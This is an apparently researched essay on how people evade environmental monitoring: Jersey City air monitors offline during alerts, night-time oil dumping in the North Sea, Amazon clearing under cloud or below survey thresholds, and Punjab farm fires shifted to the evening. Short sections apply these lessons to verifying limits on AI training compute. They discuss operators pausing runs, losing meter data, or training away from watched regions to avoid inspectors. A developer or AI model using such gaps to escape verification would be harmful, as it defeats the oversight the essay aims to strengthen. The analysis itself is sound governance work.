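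### Monitors that stopped before bad air

A continuous monitor still needs someone to keep it running. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A state-run PM2.5 monitor on the roof of a nearby fire station in Jersey City recorded none of the pollution because it was down for 13 days, its longest outage in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The outage began three days before the lanes closed, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether someone switched the monitor off.

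In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) used local officials' pollution alerts to identify when the officials expected bad air, then checked whether monitoring data went missing at those times. Jersey City had 21 separate alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. Its monitor normally produced data on 88% of days, but that share fell by 10 percentage points in the week around an alert, and by almost 29 points on the day of the alert and the day before it. When Mu and colleagues shuffled the alert dates 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles produced a change as large.

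They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, all scheduled to run every day. It flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159, as having unusual outages around alerts. Chance alone could flag about 68, so many of the flagged patterns may be coincidental. But random faults should produce as many monitors that stopped less often around alerts as monitors that stopped more often, and the excess came from those that stopped more often.

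Fourteen metropolitan areas had 60% of the flagged monitors. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area, but very few in Chicago and Philadelphia. A monitor was about 50% more likely to be flagged if its county was already violating the air standards.

EPA officials suggested that local agencies might have an innocent reason for taking monitors offline, which is to do maintenance before a period of high pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that this doesn't fit the data, because the monitors would then have missed the peaks the maintenance was meant to prepare them for. That's a good reason to doubt the explanation, although badly planned maintenance would leave the same gaps as deliberate shutdowns. Whatever the motive, if monitors tend to be off when the air is worst, the average of their readings is too low.

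This kind of outage carries little penalty under the EPA's rules. A monitor can usually miss up to 25% of its required samples each quarter, and the agency leaves the missing days out of the average, in effect assuming that the air on those days was the same as on the rest. Mu and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating the missing PM2.5 values from other monitors within 20 miles, which was possible for 39% of them. At the flagged monitors, very dirty days were more common among the missing days than among the recorded ones. Pollution would have exceeded 35 micrograms per cubic meter, the level of the daily standard, on about 2.7% of the missing days. At the other monitors, missing and recorded days looked similar.

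Another EPA scheme, the Acid Rain Program, makes the opposite assumption about missing data. Power plants must hold a tradable allowance for the sulphur dioxide they emit, and they have to measure their emissions continuously. If a plant's meter works for less than 90% of the hours, the plant must fill in the missing hours with the highest reading from the previous 720 hours. Suppose a plant normally emits one tonne an hour and recently peaked at two. It would then need allowances for 20 tonnes instead of ten to cover ten missing hours, so the owner has a strong incentive to repair the meter quickly. Switching the meter off would save allowances only if real emissions were about to exceed the recent peak.

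The programme has a nearly perfect compliance record, and Mu and colleagues report a view that this strict rule is the reason. But no one has run the same programme without the rule, so it's hard to know how much the rule contributed. For air-quality monitors, Mu and colleagues suggest a milder version of the rule, in which the EPA would use estimates from nearby monitors, at least to decide which outages to investigate.

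### Ships that waited for dark

Ship crews in the North Sea exploited a legal gap rather than a technical one. Ships build up oily waste, and some crews dump it overboard instead of paying to unload it in port. A Dutch coast guard aircraft has patrolled for slicks every day since 1992, using radar that detects them by their effect on the waves. The radar works equally well in the dark, and about 30% of the flights are at night. But it also picks up algae, seaweed and underwater sandbanks, so Dutch prosecutors want an observer on the aircraft to confirm by eye that the slick is oil.

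Vollaard (2017), in *Temporal displacement of environmental crime*, describes radar evidence of oil discharges after sunset as contestable in court. Camphuysen and Vollaard (2016), in *Oil Pollution in the Dutch Sector of the North Sea*, put the chance of a conviction for discharges in the dark at zero. This is bad for enforcement but very useful for research, because the same radar measures discharges by day and by night.

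Using flights from 1992 to 2011, Vollaard found that illegal discharges increased suddenly after sunset throughout the year. The link to sunset matters because a simple count by hour would have been misleading. During the 1990s, the radar found more and more slicks from late afternoon until 10 p.m., but that pattern did not shift with the seasons as sunset does, so the crews' working routine could explain it just as well as evasion.

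Vollaard's 2015 working paper, *Temporal Displacement of Environmental Crime*, found that the timing of discharges began to track sunset only after 1999. *Twenty years of Belgian North Sea aerial surveillance* (Lagring, Degraer and colleagues, 2012) reports that the North Sea became a "Special Area" that year under the international convention on pollution from ships. Ships in such an area may not discharge any oil from their cargo spaces, and water discharged from the engine room may contain at most 15 parts of oil per million. Crews apparently began discharging at night to avoid detection once the rules became stricter.

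*Vragen van de leden Van Gerven en Kooiman* (Van Gerven, Kooiman and Schultz van Haegen-Maas Geesteranus, 2013) contains the Dutch infrastructure minister's answers to two members of parliament. It cites a 2013 report from Tilburg University and the Dutch police academy, which estimated that ships discharged twice as much oil at night as by day. This gives an idea of the size of the effect, but the estimate compares whole nights with whole days, so it includes any discharges that would have happened at night anyway because of shipboard routine. The jump at sunset may be smaller.

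Even a night-to-day ratio of two to one amounts to few discharges, because the total had already fallen sharply. The minister put the drop in observed slicks since 1992 at about 75%. For every 100 discharges in 1992, there were about 25 two decades later, roughly 17 at night and 8 by day. If crews who weren't trying to avoid detection would have split them evenly, evasion moved about four of the original 100 from day to night. The 2015 paper likewise calls the displacement small in absolute terms. The Dutch coast guard's daytime flights could have led it to think the sea was somewhat cleaner than it was, but it was right that the sea was much cleaner than before.

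It is odd that crews bothered to hide at all. According to Camphuysen and Vollaard, the aircraft is in the air only 15% of the time, can't link nine out of ten slicks to a ship, and sees prosecutors drop about half of the cases against the ships it does identify. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.75% that a discharge leads to a penalty. Dutch fines for discharging oil and other harmful substances have ranged from €1,500 to €45,000 since 2008, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2015). The expected fine is therefore at most about €340. (This is only a rough average, and the risk by day must be higher than the risk at night.)

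Crews probably wait for dark because it is little trouble. Once a crew has decided to dump its waste, it weighs the expected fine against a few hours' delay, and even €340 may be worth avoiding. The Belgian drivers in the previous section mostly didn't find it worthwhile to travel hours earlier to avoid a speed check, but a crew with a full waste tank can usually wait until evening, much as a sawmill with spare capacity can shift its work by a day.

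Belgium has tried to close the gap with larger fines at night. Its maximum of €1 million can double for offences between sunset and sunrise, while the Dutch maximum in 2013 was €780,000 at any hour. But if courts never convict anyone for night-time offences, doubling the fine achieves nothing, and better evidence would help more. Dutch MPs asked about ejectable buoys that would strengthen the case against a suspected ship at night. The minister replied that the coast guard didn't use them because the operation was complicated and the result uncertain.

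### Metering a data centre

Like the ships and sawmills, a data centre can change when it operates, because its operator can pause a training run and resume it later from a saved copy. So inspectors should arrive unannounced, and continuous meters should cover the time between visits. If a site with 10,000 H100s were allowed to lose 25% of its meter data over 100 days, as an American air monitor is, the missing 6 million chip-hours would be enough for eight training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. A verifier should therefore count every missing hour as an hour of forbidden training at full capacity. Filling gaps with the recent peak, as the Acid Rain Program does, would be too lenient for a site that had been idle for a month. The parties should also agree in advance which readings count as proof. Otherwise an operator could dispute them as easily as a ship's captain can dispute a radar image taken at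 night.

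## Natural experiments on cloud cover and the force of penalties

Ship crews know when the sun will set, and American officials knew which days their monitors would run, but nobody can predict cloud cover months ahead. When cloud happens to hide a place from a satellite, fewer inspectors go there, more or less by chance. Researchers can therefore estimate how much inspectors achieve by comparing such places with others. Economists have done this for the Brazilian Amazon, where satellite alerts have guided environmental inspectors since 2004.

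### Brazil's alert system

In the early 2000s, Brazil was clearing more tropical forest than any other country. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) reports that, according to officials, over 90% of the clearing in the Amazon was illegal. Landowners there may clear at most 20% of a property, and only with a permit. Most people who cleared forest wanted to create pasture or cropland or to claim public land.

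Ibama, the federal environmental agency, had to police about 4 million square kilometres using a telephone hotline, its own intelligence and short-range aircraft such as helicopters. Its officers often arrived too late to use their strongest penalties. An officer who finds a tractor at work can seize or destroy it on the spot, but owners rarely leave expensive machines behind once they have finished.

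INPE, Brazil's space research institute, built an alert system called DETER to get officers to clearings sooner. INPE compared images of the same place on different dates, taken by NASA's MODIS instrument with pixels 250 metres wide, and sent Ibama the coordinates of any forest that had disappeared. MODIS provided images daily, but alerts went out every two weeks at first, and every weekday from 2011. Sharper satellite images later lowered the minimum clearing size for an alert from 25 hectares to 3, according to *Forest Guardians* (Pivetta, 2024). In September 2025, INPE extended the daily alerts to the grasslands and savannas that make up about 20% of the Amazon biome, according to *Brazil has new system for daily monitoring of Amazon* (Agência Brasil, 2025).

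Cloud was a serious problem throughout because it hid the ground from the satellites. According to *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), an earlier version of the economists' study, cloud hid on average 46% of a municipality's area for an entire month at a time between 2006 and 2016. The yearly average ranged from 35% to 65%.

### Cloud as an instrument

The effect of Ibama's officers on clearing is hard to measure because Ibama sends them to the places with the most clearing. In the raw data, this roughly cancels out the reduction in clearing that enforcement causes. When Assunção and colleagues simply compared fines with the following year's clearing, they found almost no relationship, which could be misread as evidence that enforcement is useless.

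They avoided this problem by using an instrumental variable, something that changes the supposed cause (here, enforcement) but can affect the outcome (clearing) only through that cause. Cloud is a good candidate because it prevents alerts, and so keeps officers away, but doesn't directly affect clearing.

Assunção and colleagues first estimated how many fewer fines Ibama issues in a municipality when cloud hides more of it. They then tested whether only the differences in fines that cloud predicts explain how much forest people cleared the following year. This excludes differences that arose because Ibama issued more fines where clearing was already high.

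Cloud tends to come with rain, which affects farming, so the economists controlled for rainfall and temperature. They also controlled for farm prices, permanent differences between municipalities and changes that affected the whole Amazon in a given year. To measure clearing without interference from the same cloud, they used PRODES, INPE's annual survey, which is based on the clearest dry-season images from a different, sharper satellite. Forest cleared under cloud in February is usually still bare when PRODES maps it months later.

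The data covered 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. There were no usable records of where Ibama had sent its officers, so the number of fines for illegal clearing served as a proxy for their presence. Officers issue a fine for almost every violation they find, whatever other penalties they add.

When cloud hid 10 percentage points more of a municipality, Ibama issued 5.6% fewer fines there that year. In monthly data, the drop came about two months after the cloud, which fits the time it takes to visit a site and process a penalty. In the second step, 50% more enforcement led to about 25% less clearing the following year. An average municipality had about 10 fines and 13 square kilometres of clearing a year, so five more fines saved roughly 3 square kilometres of forest.

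Assunção and colleagues can't say why this happened. The officers may have scared landowners into obeying the law, or they may have destroyed the machines that landowners would have used next.

### How solid the estimate is

The most convincing check uses the years before DETER. If cloud affected clearing in some other way, such as through the farming season, the link should have existed then too. Assunção and colleagues tested this with NASA cloud data. From 2006 onwards, cloudier years led to more clearing the following year. Before DETER there was mostly no link, and in 2002 more cloud was linked to less clearing. They also found that cloud in one year didn't predict clearing the year before, which it might have done if cloudy places had more clearing for some unrelated reason.

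The result also held up with different weather data, with controls for other conservation policies and in a sample of only the more heavily forested municipalities. But the statistics are weaker than these checks suggest. Economists judge whether an instrument is strong enough by its F-statistic, which they usually want to be at least 10. Here it is 10.1, and it falls slightly below 10 in several of the checks. When the economists allowed for shocks that hit a whole state at once, the main effect was significant only at the 8% level.

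Assunção and colleagues' estimates of the total forest saved are much less reliable. PRODES recorded 69,500 square kilometres of clearing from 2007 to 2016. They simulated the same period with no fines from Ibama and got 338,000 square kilometres, almost five times as much. With fines at their average level from before DETER, they got 279,000.

The larger figure averages 33,800 square kilometres a year for ten years, which is more than the worst single year in INPE's records, about 29,000. The simulation also extrapolates a long way, from modest differences caused by cloud to a complete absence of enforcement. It uses a version of the model in which each fine saves a fixed share of a municipality's area, so very large municipalities have a large influence on the total. In the main version, a municipality with average numbers of fines and clearings would have lost only about 70% more forest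 without any enforcement. The 279,000 figure also treats the whole change in fines after 2004 as an effect of DETER. Brazil launched DETER as part of a wider plan against deforestation, so some of that change might have happened anyway.

It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that enforcement reduced clearing, but not that it prevented four-fifths of it.

### Whether the clearing moved

The 2019 working paper finds that more enforcement in one municipality was followed by less clearing in neighbouring ones, rather than the increase expected if enforcement had displaced clearing. This holds whether neighbours are defined as municipalities that share a border, the three nearest, or those within 100 kilometres. The reason may be that news of a raid travels, or that the same people work on both sides of a boundary.

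That is good evidence against displacement over short distances, although the main text of the published article omits the test. The test can't rule out displacement to a distant part of the Amazon, or to clearings too small to trigger an alert, which the next section covers.

The working paper argues that landowners are unlikely to have used the cloud itself as cover, because cloud cover varies so much within a year. Someone who clears forest under cloud needs the land for years afterwards, and the cleared land will be visible on the next clear day. The published figures fit this argument. If landowners had waited for cloud, clearing should have risen in the cloudy year itself, but it rose only in the year after, once fewer officers had come.

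Some evidence from Maranhão, a state on the eastern edge of the Amazon, supports the other side. The boundary of the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that Brazil created in 1953 to promote development, runs through the state, and DETER covered the forest on only one side of it. Sales, Strobl and Elliott (2022), in *Cloud cover and its impact on Brazil's deforestation satellite monitoring program*, used a survival model, which estimates how the risk that a piece of forest will be cleared changes over time. They found that after DETER began, more forest was cleared in cloudier years on the monitored side. They estimate that without cloud, Brazil would have avoided clearing equivalent to almost 7% of the study region.

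This design is useful because it includes an unmonitored side for comparison. Forest law is stricter inside the Legal Amazon, but that can't explain why clearing follows the weather. In Maranhão, unlike in the Amazon-wide study, clearing rose in the cloudy years themselves. Landowners may have taken advantage of the cloud or reacted quickly when officers stopped coming, and either would produce this pattern.

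### Clearing in the rainy season

A landowner who regularly wanted to hide clearing under cloud would clear in the rainy season. *Configuration Assessment of Deter-RT* (Reis, Doblas and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud can be pervasive over the Amazon from November to April. But the evidence that clearing has moved into those months is weak.

Some clearing does happen in the wet season. Censipam (2026), a federal agency that monitors the Amazon, counted about 700 square kilometres of it in the Amazon biome from January to March 2026. INPE's total for the year to July 2026 was 3,335 square kilometres, so roughly a fifth of the year's clearing took place in a quarter of the year. The counts don't match exactly because Censipam includes regrown forest, for example, and INPE doesn't. A single wet season also can't show whether the share has risen since 2004. Clearing still happens mainly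 in the dry season, which is why INPE starts its deforestation year in August.

The official dates aren't much help either, because DETER dates a clearing by the image in which it appears. Forest cleared under cloud in February might be recorded in May, so the alerts understate rainy-season clearing and could hide a real shift in timing. Radar could date the clearings properly, but free and frequent radar images of the Amazon go back only to 2014, a decade after DETER started, so there is no good baseline from before DETER.

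Cloud probably delays detection in most cases rather than preventing it. DETER's alerts covered 2,874 square kilometres in the year to July 2026, according to *Decline in Alerts Paves the Way for Zero Deforestation in the Amazon* (Subtil, 2026). That is 86% of the PRODES total, although the two systems won't have recorded exactly the same clearings. A delay still helps the landowner by giving them time to remove the tractor.

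### Radar through cloud

Radar should shorten that delay. Standing forest reflects more of a satellite's microwaves back than freshly cleared ground does, so clearing weakens the returned signal. INPE's radar system, which Doblas, Reis and colleagues describe in *DETER-R* (2022), compared each new image with the median of earlier ones and flagged any drop larger than a threshold.

Radar also produces false alarms, and INPE reduced them by requiring a stronger signal farther from earlier clearings. Isolated clearings deep in untouched forest are rare, so a weak signal there is more likely to be an error. This rule makes sense for ordinary landowners, but it helps anyone willing to clear somewhere new avoid detection. An AI verifier that concentrated on regions with known data centres would have the same weakness.

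Brazil's use of radar has been patchy. In February 2020, INPE began trials of DETER Intenso, which combined optical and radar images in seven high-priority areas totalling 642,000 square kilometres. A satellite passed over them every one or two days. However, *Report on identification of priority areas to combat deforestation in Legal Amazon* counts about 56,000 alerts from the system using its optical sensors alone. DETER-R ran from 2021 to 2024, and Reis and colleagues report that INPE discontinued it because it depended on Google's Earth Engine computing platform. In August 2025, every DETER system in operation relied on optical images again, and the radar replacement was still in development. Other organisations' radar systems remain available, including TropiSCO, which has covered tropical forests on three continents since 2022.

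Sales and colleagues expected cloud to matter less if DETER Intenso replaced the older system. That is plausible, but INPE introduced both radar systems while deforestation was getting worse. Brazil was losing more than 10,000 square kilometres of forest a year, which hadn't happened since 2008.

### The penalties that hurt

Fines are Ibama's most common penalty, but most of the deterrence probably comes from something else. Assunção and colleagues note that the collection rate for environmental fines in the Amazon is low. This doesn't undermine their study, because they use fines only as a sign that officers were present, but it leaves open what deterred landowners.

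One answer is losing their equipment. Suppose an officer fines a landowner $100,000 and landowners pay one in twenty such fines. The expected cost is $5,000. If the officer also destroys a tractor worth $100,000, the landowner loses the full amount that day and can't recover the tractor on appeal. Unlike the fine, this penalty depends on a fast alert. That may be why DETER could make such a difference in a country that was bad at collecting fines.

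Ibama can also place an embargo on illegally cleared land, which restricts its use and makes it harder for the owner to get a farm loan. Officers don't have to catch anyone in the act, and the land can't move, so an embargo can penalize even someone who cleared land under cloud cover, if the authorities can work out who is responsible. That is difficult in much of the Amazon, where ownership is often uncertain. The effect of embargoes alone is also hard to measure, because officers can combine them with fines and seizures.

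Since 2008, Brazil has also put pressure on whole municipalities by publishing a list of those with the worst recent deforestation. Landholders in listed municipalities can face stricter licensing, closer monitoring and sanctions from companies that buy their products. According to the working paper, several studies agree that the list reduced clearing but disagree about how. In the economists' own data, listing had no clear separate effect once they accounted for enforcement, which suggests that it worked mainly by bringing in more officers.

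### When the response stopped

A rougher test came when Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019 and shelved Brazil's 2004 plan against deforestation. His government also stopped imposing sanctions for illegal clearing detected by satellite, which are widely seen as the most effective tool, according to ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026). During his four-year presidency, deforestation rose by about 60% and Brazil lost more than 45,000 square kilometres of forest.

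The satellites kept working. The government dismissed INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão, in August 2019 after he publicly defended the deforestation figures against Bolsonaro's criticism, but INPE went on issuing alerts and publishing annual totals. Imazon, a Brazilian research institute, and MapBiomas, a network of universities, companies and campaign groups, also published their own figures. Anyone could see the surge in these figures, including the officials who could have acted on it.

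Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in January 2023, revived the plan and restored the sanctions. His government also proposed barring properties with illegal deforestation from bank loans. The totals have fallen every year since:

| Year to July | Forest cleared in the Legal Amazon (km²) | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 11,600 | – |
| 2023 | 9,001 | −22% |
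| 2024 | 6,518 | −28% |
| 2025 | 5,796 | −11% |
| 2026 | 3,335 | −42% |

The last two figures come from INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025) and *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²*. The 2026 estimate is the lowest since records began in 1988. These totals leave out forest that fire, drought or logging has damaged but not cleared. Such damage affects about 40% of the Amazon, and in recent years it has spread faster than clearing.

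This is weaker evidence than the cloud study, because many other things change with a new president. Landowners may have cleared more under Bolsonaro because they expected him to legalise their claims, and farm prices may also have contributed. But deforestation rose when enforcement weakened and fell when it returned, which is more persuasive than a change in one direction. Ritchie (2026), in *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record*, notes that deforestation also fell by three-quarters from its peak during Lula's first period in office.

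The surge was also about as large as the economists' work implied. In November 2019, the working paper estimated that halving enforcement would raise clearing by 44%. The government had by then proposed cutting funds for environmental monitoring and enforcement by up to half. The match may be partly luck, since it isn't clear how far enforcement fell.

The cloud study and the political record both suggest that alerts deter clearing only as far as people expect someone to respond. When cloud blocked the alerts, clearing rose because fewer officers came. Under Bolsonaro the alerts continued, but clearing still rose because the government had stopped acting on them.

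### What should follow an alert about AI

For AI, the nearest equivalent to destroying a tractor is confiscating the chips. A 100-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s, which would cost around $90 million at 2025 prices, or 90 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. Confiscation would also end the run, so the developer would lose the gain as well as the chips. If the gain were $1 billion, the verifier would have to catch about 92% of violations to deter them, compared with 99.9% for the fine. Because that rate is still high, confiscation would work best alongside other penalties. But it would give companies that rent out chips a strong reason to check what their customers are doing. As with the tractors, inspectors would have to arrive before the training run ends.

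No inspector can confiscate chips from a powerful state that refuses to hand them over. Other countries would have to respond, for example by cutting off its supply of new chips or resuming their own training runs. A future government might be as unwilling to do that as Bolsonaro's was to punish landowners. A treaty could make inaction less likely by fixing the response in advance. Chip deliveries might stop automatically a set number of days after inspectors confirm a violation, unless the other parties vote publicly to continue them. A government that wanted to ignore the violation would then have to win that vote, whereas Bolsonaro's government only had to stop sending penalties.

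## Comparisons of two sensors: forests, farm fires, city air and ships

The cloud study used PRODES, INPE's annual survey, to track deforestation and treated it as a neutral measure. But the Brazilian government has also used PRODES to punish landowners since 2008, so they have a reason to clear forest in ways the survey doesn't record. If many did, some of the clearing that enforcement seemed to prevent happened but wasn't counted.

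Researchers can test for evasion of an official sensor by comparing it with a second sensor that nobody uses for punishment. Suppose each records about 100 violations a year. A few years after the government starts fining people on the official sensor's evidence, that sensor records 30 and the independent one 60. Violations have probably fallen by 40% rather than 70%, and some violators may have learned what the official sensor misses. Crop prices or the weather can't easily explain the gap, because they would affect both readings.

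Evasion is only one possible explanation for a gap between the two sensors. The independent sensor may have become more sensitive, or the official one may always have missed some kind of violation that happened not to decline. The case for evasion is stronger if the readings diverge when punishment starts, and if the gap is widest among people who know how the official system works.

### Clearings that Brazil's survey leaves out

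From 2008, Brazil matched PRODES maps with property records to find the owners of newly cleared land, who could face fines, embargoes or prison. It also restricted credit in counties where PRODES recorded heavy forest loss. PRODES leaves out clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares, the area of a square 250 metres on each side, and it doesn't cover dry forest. It also doesn't re-examine land already marked as deforested, so it misses the clearing of secondary forest, which has grown back.

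*Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) compared PRODES with Global Forest Change (GFC), a worldwide map of tree loss from the University of Maryland that has none of these exclusions. Both draw mainly on the Landsat satellites, whose pixels are 30 metres wide, so a clearing of 6.25 hectares, the PRODES detection threshold, covers about 70 pixels. The threshold is therefore an administrative choice rather than a limit of the satellites' resolution.

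| Forest loss per year in the Amazon biome | PRODES | GFC |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2008 | about 19,000 km² | about 20,000 km² |
| 2009–2013 | about 5,000 km² | about 10,000 km², with spikes near 15,000 in 2010 and 2012 |

The yearly differences between GFC and PRODES were not statistically significant up to 2008 (p = 0.49), but they were afterwards (p = 0.007). These tests used only seven and five years of data, respectively. NASA's satellite count of fires followed GFC, not PRODES.

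Richards and colleagues then divided the region into 4,931 squares and compared how the two datasets changed in each. They estimate that PRODES missed nearly 9,000 square kilometres of clearing after 2008, roughly 1,800 a year, that it would have recorded if it had continued to track GFC. Adding this clearing to the official figures reduces the decline only from 74% to 64%.

Most of the clearing that PRODES leaves out is in small patches. GFC recorded 5,000 to 6,000 square kilometres a year in patches below PRODES's 6.25-hectare minimum, about 2,500 on land that PRODES had already marked as deforested, and about 500 in dry or riverside forest. These exclusions also matter for climate policy, because Brazil used PRODES to estimate its emissions. For 2009 to 2013, Richards and colleagues calculated emissions of about 250 million tonnes of carbon from the PRODES maps and more than 500 million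 from GFC.

### Whether landowners were hiding

One reason for doubt is that the two datasets measure different things. GFC counts any loss of tree cover, including forest that burned but was not cleared. Its two spikes came in years when NASA's fire count also jumped, and 2010 was a severe drought year. The GFC team also changed its processing for data from 2011 onward and warns users to be careful when comparing those data with earlier years.

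The totals for 2002 to 2008 also agreed partly by chance. About 73% of the loss in PRODES also appeared in GFC. If that share held in every year, both datasets recorded the same 14,000 or so square kilometres of loss a year before 2009. About 5,000 more appeared only in PRODES and 6,000 only in GFC, and these almost cancelled out. After 2008, PRODES-only loss fell to little more than 1,000, while GFC-only loss was still between 6,000 and 8,000, depending on how much weight the two spikes get. The totals would therefore have diverged even if no landowner had changed tactics.

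On these rough figures, the clearing outside PRODES grew by 2,000 square kilometres a year at most. That upper figure is close to the published estimate, and the lower one implies no growth at all. (Some displacement could hide even in a constant amount, if lower crop prices would otherwise have reduced it.)

Small clearings came to make up a larger share of deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon because large ones became rare. A government would hope to see that change, so it doesn't by itself show evasion. Rosa, Souza and Ewers (2012), in *Changes in Size of Deforested Patches in the Brazilian Amazon*, found that clearings of 6.25 to 50 hectares made up 30% of deforestation in 2002 and 73% in 2009. But the number of such clearings hardly changed. Applying these percentages to INPE's totals gives about 6,500 square kilometres of small clearings in 2002 and 5,500 in 2009.

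There is some evidence that clearings smaller than the PRODES minimum really did increase. *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia* (Kalamandeen et al., 2018) counted 34% more clearings of under one hectare in 2008–2014 than in 2001–2007. But it also used GFC data, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. It also covers Peru and Bolivia, where PRODES doesn't affect anyone's behaviour.

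Small clearings could also come from small farmers who were never trying to hide them. Godar and colleagues (2014), in *Actor-specific contributions to the deforestation slowdown in the Brazilian Amazon*, found that deforestation fell by 68 to 85% among every class of landowner between 2004 and 2011, but that smallholders' share of the remaining deforestation rose by 69%. But the gap between PRODES and GFC was widest in northern Mato Grosso and northeastern Pará, which have many large commercial farms. Landowners there were more likely to have hired mapping experts to register their properties, and those experts had to understand how the government classified each piece of forest. Richards and colleagues argue that these landowners had the knowledge to avoid detection and the most to gain from new land.

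This is the best evidence for deliberate evasion, but it concerns squares of land 30 kilometres wide, not individual owners. Together, the studies show that PRODES recorded a smaller share of all forest loss once large clearings became rare, but they don't show how much of that change was deliberate. Some of the enforcement effect estimated in the cloud study may therefore be a move to clearings below 6.25 hectares, although probably not most of it.

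### Farm fires that moved to the evening

The evidence from India is easier to interpret because the monitoring gap falls at certain times of day, and a satellite that observes all day can detect a shift in burning to those times. In August 2021 the Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM), which oversees air pollution policy around Delhi, settled on a standard method for counting farm fires with the polar-orbiting MODIS and VIIRS instruments.

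Scientists at the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) studied the same fires from 2020 to 2024 with Europe's geostationary Meteosat satellites. They found that peak burning moved from about 1.30 p.m. in 2020 to about 5 p.m. in 2024, according to NASA. ThePrint's *Are farm fires going uncounted?* adds that the burning was still between noon and 2 p.m. in 2021, the year of the new protocol, and that the late peak appeared in 2022. The fires also became concentrated in fewer hours, which the ISRO scientists interpreted as "an informed adjustment by farmers".

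iFOREST, an Indian environmental research group, reached a similar conclusion with Meteosat images taken every 15 minutes. Only 3% of large fires in Punjab occurred after 3 p.m. in 2021, but more than 90% did in 2024 and 2025, according to The Week's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025). Over those four years the polar satellites' fire count fell by 92% in Punjab and 90% in Haryana, as Shaastra's *No smoke without fire* reports.

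iFOREST also mapped burn scars, which stay visible whatever time the fire started, using Sentinel-2, a European satellite with much sharper images. Burnt area in Punjab had fallen by 37% from its peak, and in Haryana by 25%. Farmers really were burning less, but the decline was much smaller than the official count suggested. Dividing one change by the other (0.08 by 0.63 for Punjab) gives a rough measure of the damage to the count. For each square kilometre burnt, it registered about an eighth as many fires in 2025 as it had at the peak.

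Jethva's figures from the South Korean satellite don't match the official trend either. In them, the 2025 season in Punjab and Haryana ranks above 2019, 2020 and 2024 but below 2021 to 2023, according to NASA. The late peak is also unlikely to be an artefact of Meteosat, since his data come from a different instrument and show the same shift.

### Other reasons for the low count

The polar satellites miss many fires for reasons unrelated to the time of day. Rafiuddin, Ignatious and Rishikesh P (2025), in *Why satellites may be undercounting Punjab's farm fires*, report that satellite fire sensors detected only seven of 169 fires visible in high-resolution images. Coarse pixels are one cause. If the satellites had always missed the same proportion of fires, the count would be too low every year but would still fall at the same rate as the actual number of fires. Missed fires can explain a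 92% fall only if the proportion missed grew, as it would if burning moved to the evening.

Meteosat's pixels are at least three kilometres wide, so the 90% figure applies only to large fires, and small ones may start at different times. Data from Haryana also casts doubt on the idea that the 2021 protocol caused the shift, because most large fires there have started after 3 p.m. since 2019. Farmers in Haryana may have been responding to earlier satellite monitoring or waiting for local inspectors to go home. Waiting for inspectors would also be evasion, but a better satellite wouldn't show why farmers burned late.

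Ravindra Khaiwal, a public health researcher in Chandigarh, rejects the theory. He wrote that over 95% of fires are detected in morning passes and that better enforcement and alternatives to burning are the likely reasons for the decline. The first point is a weak objection, because a satellite that doesn't pass over at 5 p.m. can't show that nothing is burning then. The second is partly right, given the smaller burnt area.

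The satellite data doesn't show farmers' intent, but ThePrint has documented farmers who changed the time of their fires to avoid detection. Together with the timing of fires in Punjab, that reporting makes a stronger case for evasion than the evidence from the Amazon does.

The error has also carried over into other official figures. In mid-November 2025, a government model attributed almost 25% of Delhi's pollution to stubble burning. That model uses the MODIS and VIIRS counts, so it isn't an independent check on them.

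### What officials changed in 2026

Officials responded before the 2026 season, mostly by adding other kinds of monitoring to the old count. In July, CAQM asked Punjab and Haryana to buy drones that could find fires as they happened (Bajwa, *CAQM asks Punjab, Haryana to procure drones*, 2026). In September, it asked ISRO for a more accurate method that would also distinguish between weak and intense fires (Hindustan Times, *CAQM asks Isro to improve stubble burning accuracy*, 2026). In October, the central government told the states to watch for burning after 3 p.m. (Hindustan Times, *Centre issues instructions for states to monitor stubble burning after 3pm*, 2026). CAQM also discussed checking satellite maps of burnt area against the fields (IANS, *CAQM reviews steps against stubble burning in Punjab, Haryana*, 2026).

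CAQM had called for 125 drones in Punjab, but only 66 were flying by 21 October. Jagran gives the small number of recorded fires as the reason. Haryana had deployed 20 out of 50. So at least in Punjab, officials searched less for evening fires because of a count that misses them.

People also continued to treat the old count as authoritative. On 9 November, Jagran reported an Indian Council of Agricultural Research finding that burning in the two states had fallen by more than 90% in six years. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Farm fires, the missing numbers, and why real numbers are an undercount* (2026) concluded that the NASA-based count had missed most of the burning since 2022.

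Punjab ended the season with 7,206 recorded fires, 41% more than in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Punjab logs highest number of farm fires with 41% hike* (2026). The cause is unclear. Farmers may have burned more, perhaps because the alternatives are expensive for small farms, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Punjab's Stubble-Burning Crisis Persists As Alternatives Are Costly For Small Farmers*. Or the new evening patrols may have persuaded some of them to burn at midday, in which case the count would rise without any extra burning. Madhya Pradesh's count fell from 17,067 to 6,895, but without data on timing nobody can say whether farmers there stopped burning or just started later.

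A simple check suggests that the count of 7,206 fires is far too low. Hindustan Times' *Correct count of farm fires needed* (2026) puts Punjab's rice straw for the season at 19 million tonnes or more and cites official estimates that farmers burn about a third of it. That is over 6 million tonnes, or nearly 900 tonnes per recorded fire. A hectare of rice leaves around 6 tonnes of straw, so each fire would have to cover almost 150 hectares, while the average farm in Punjab is smaller than four hectares.

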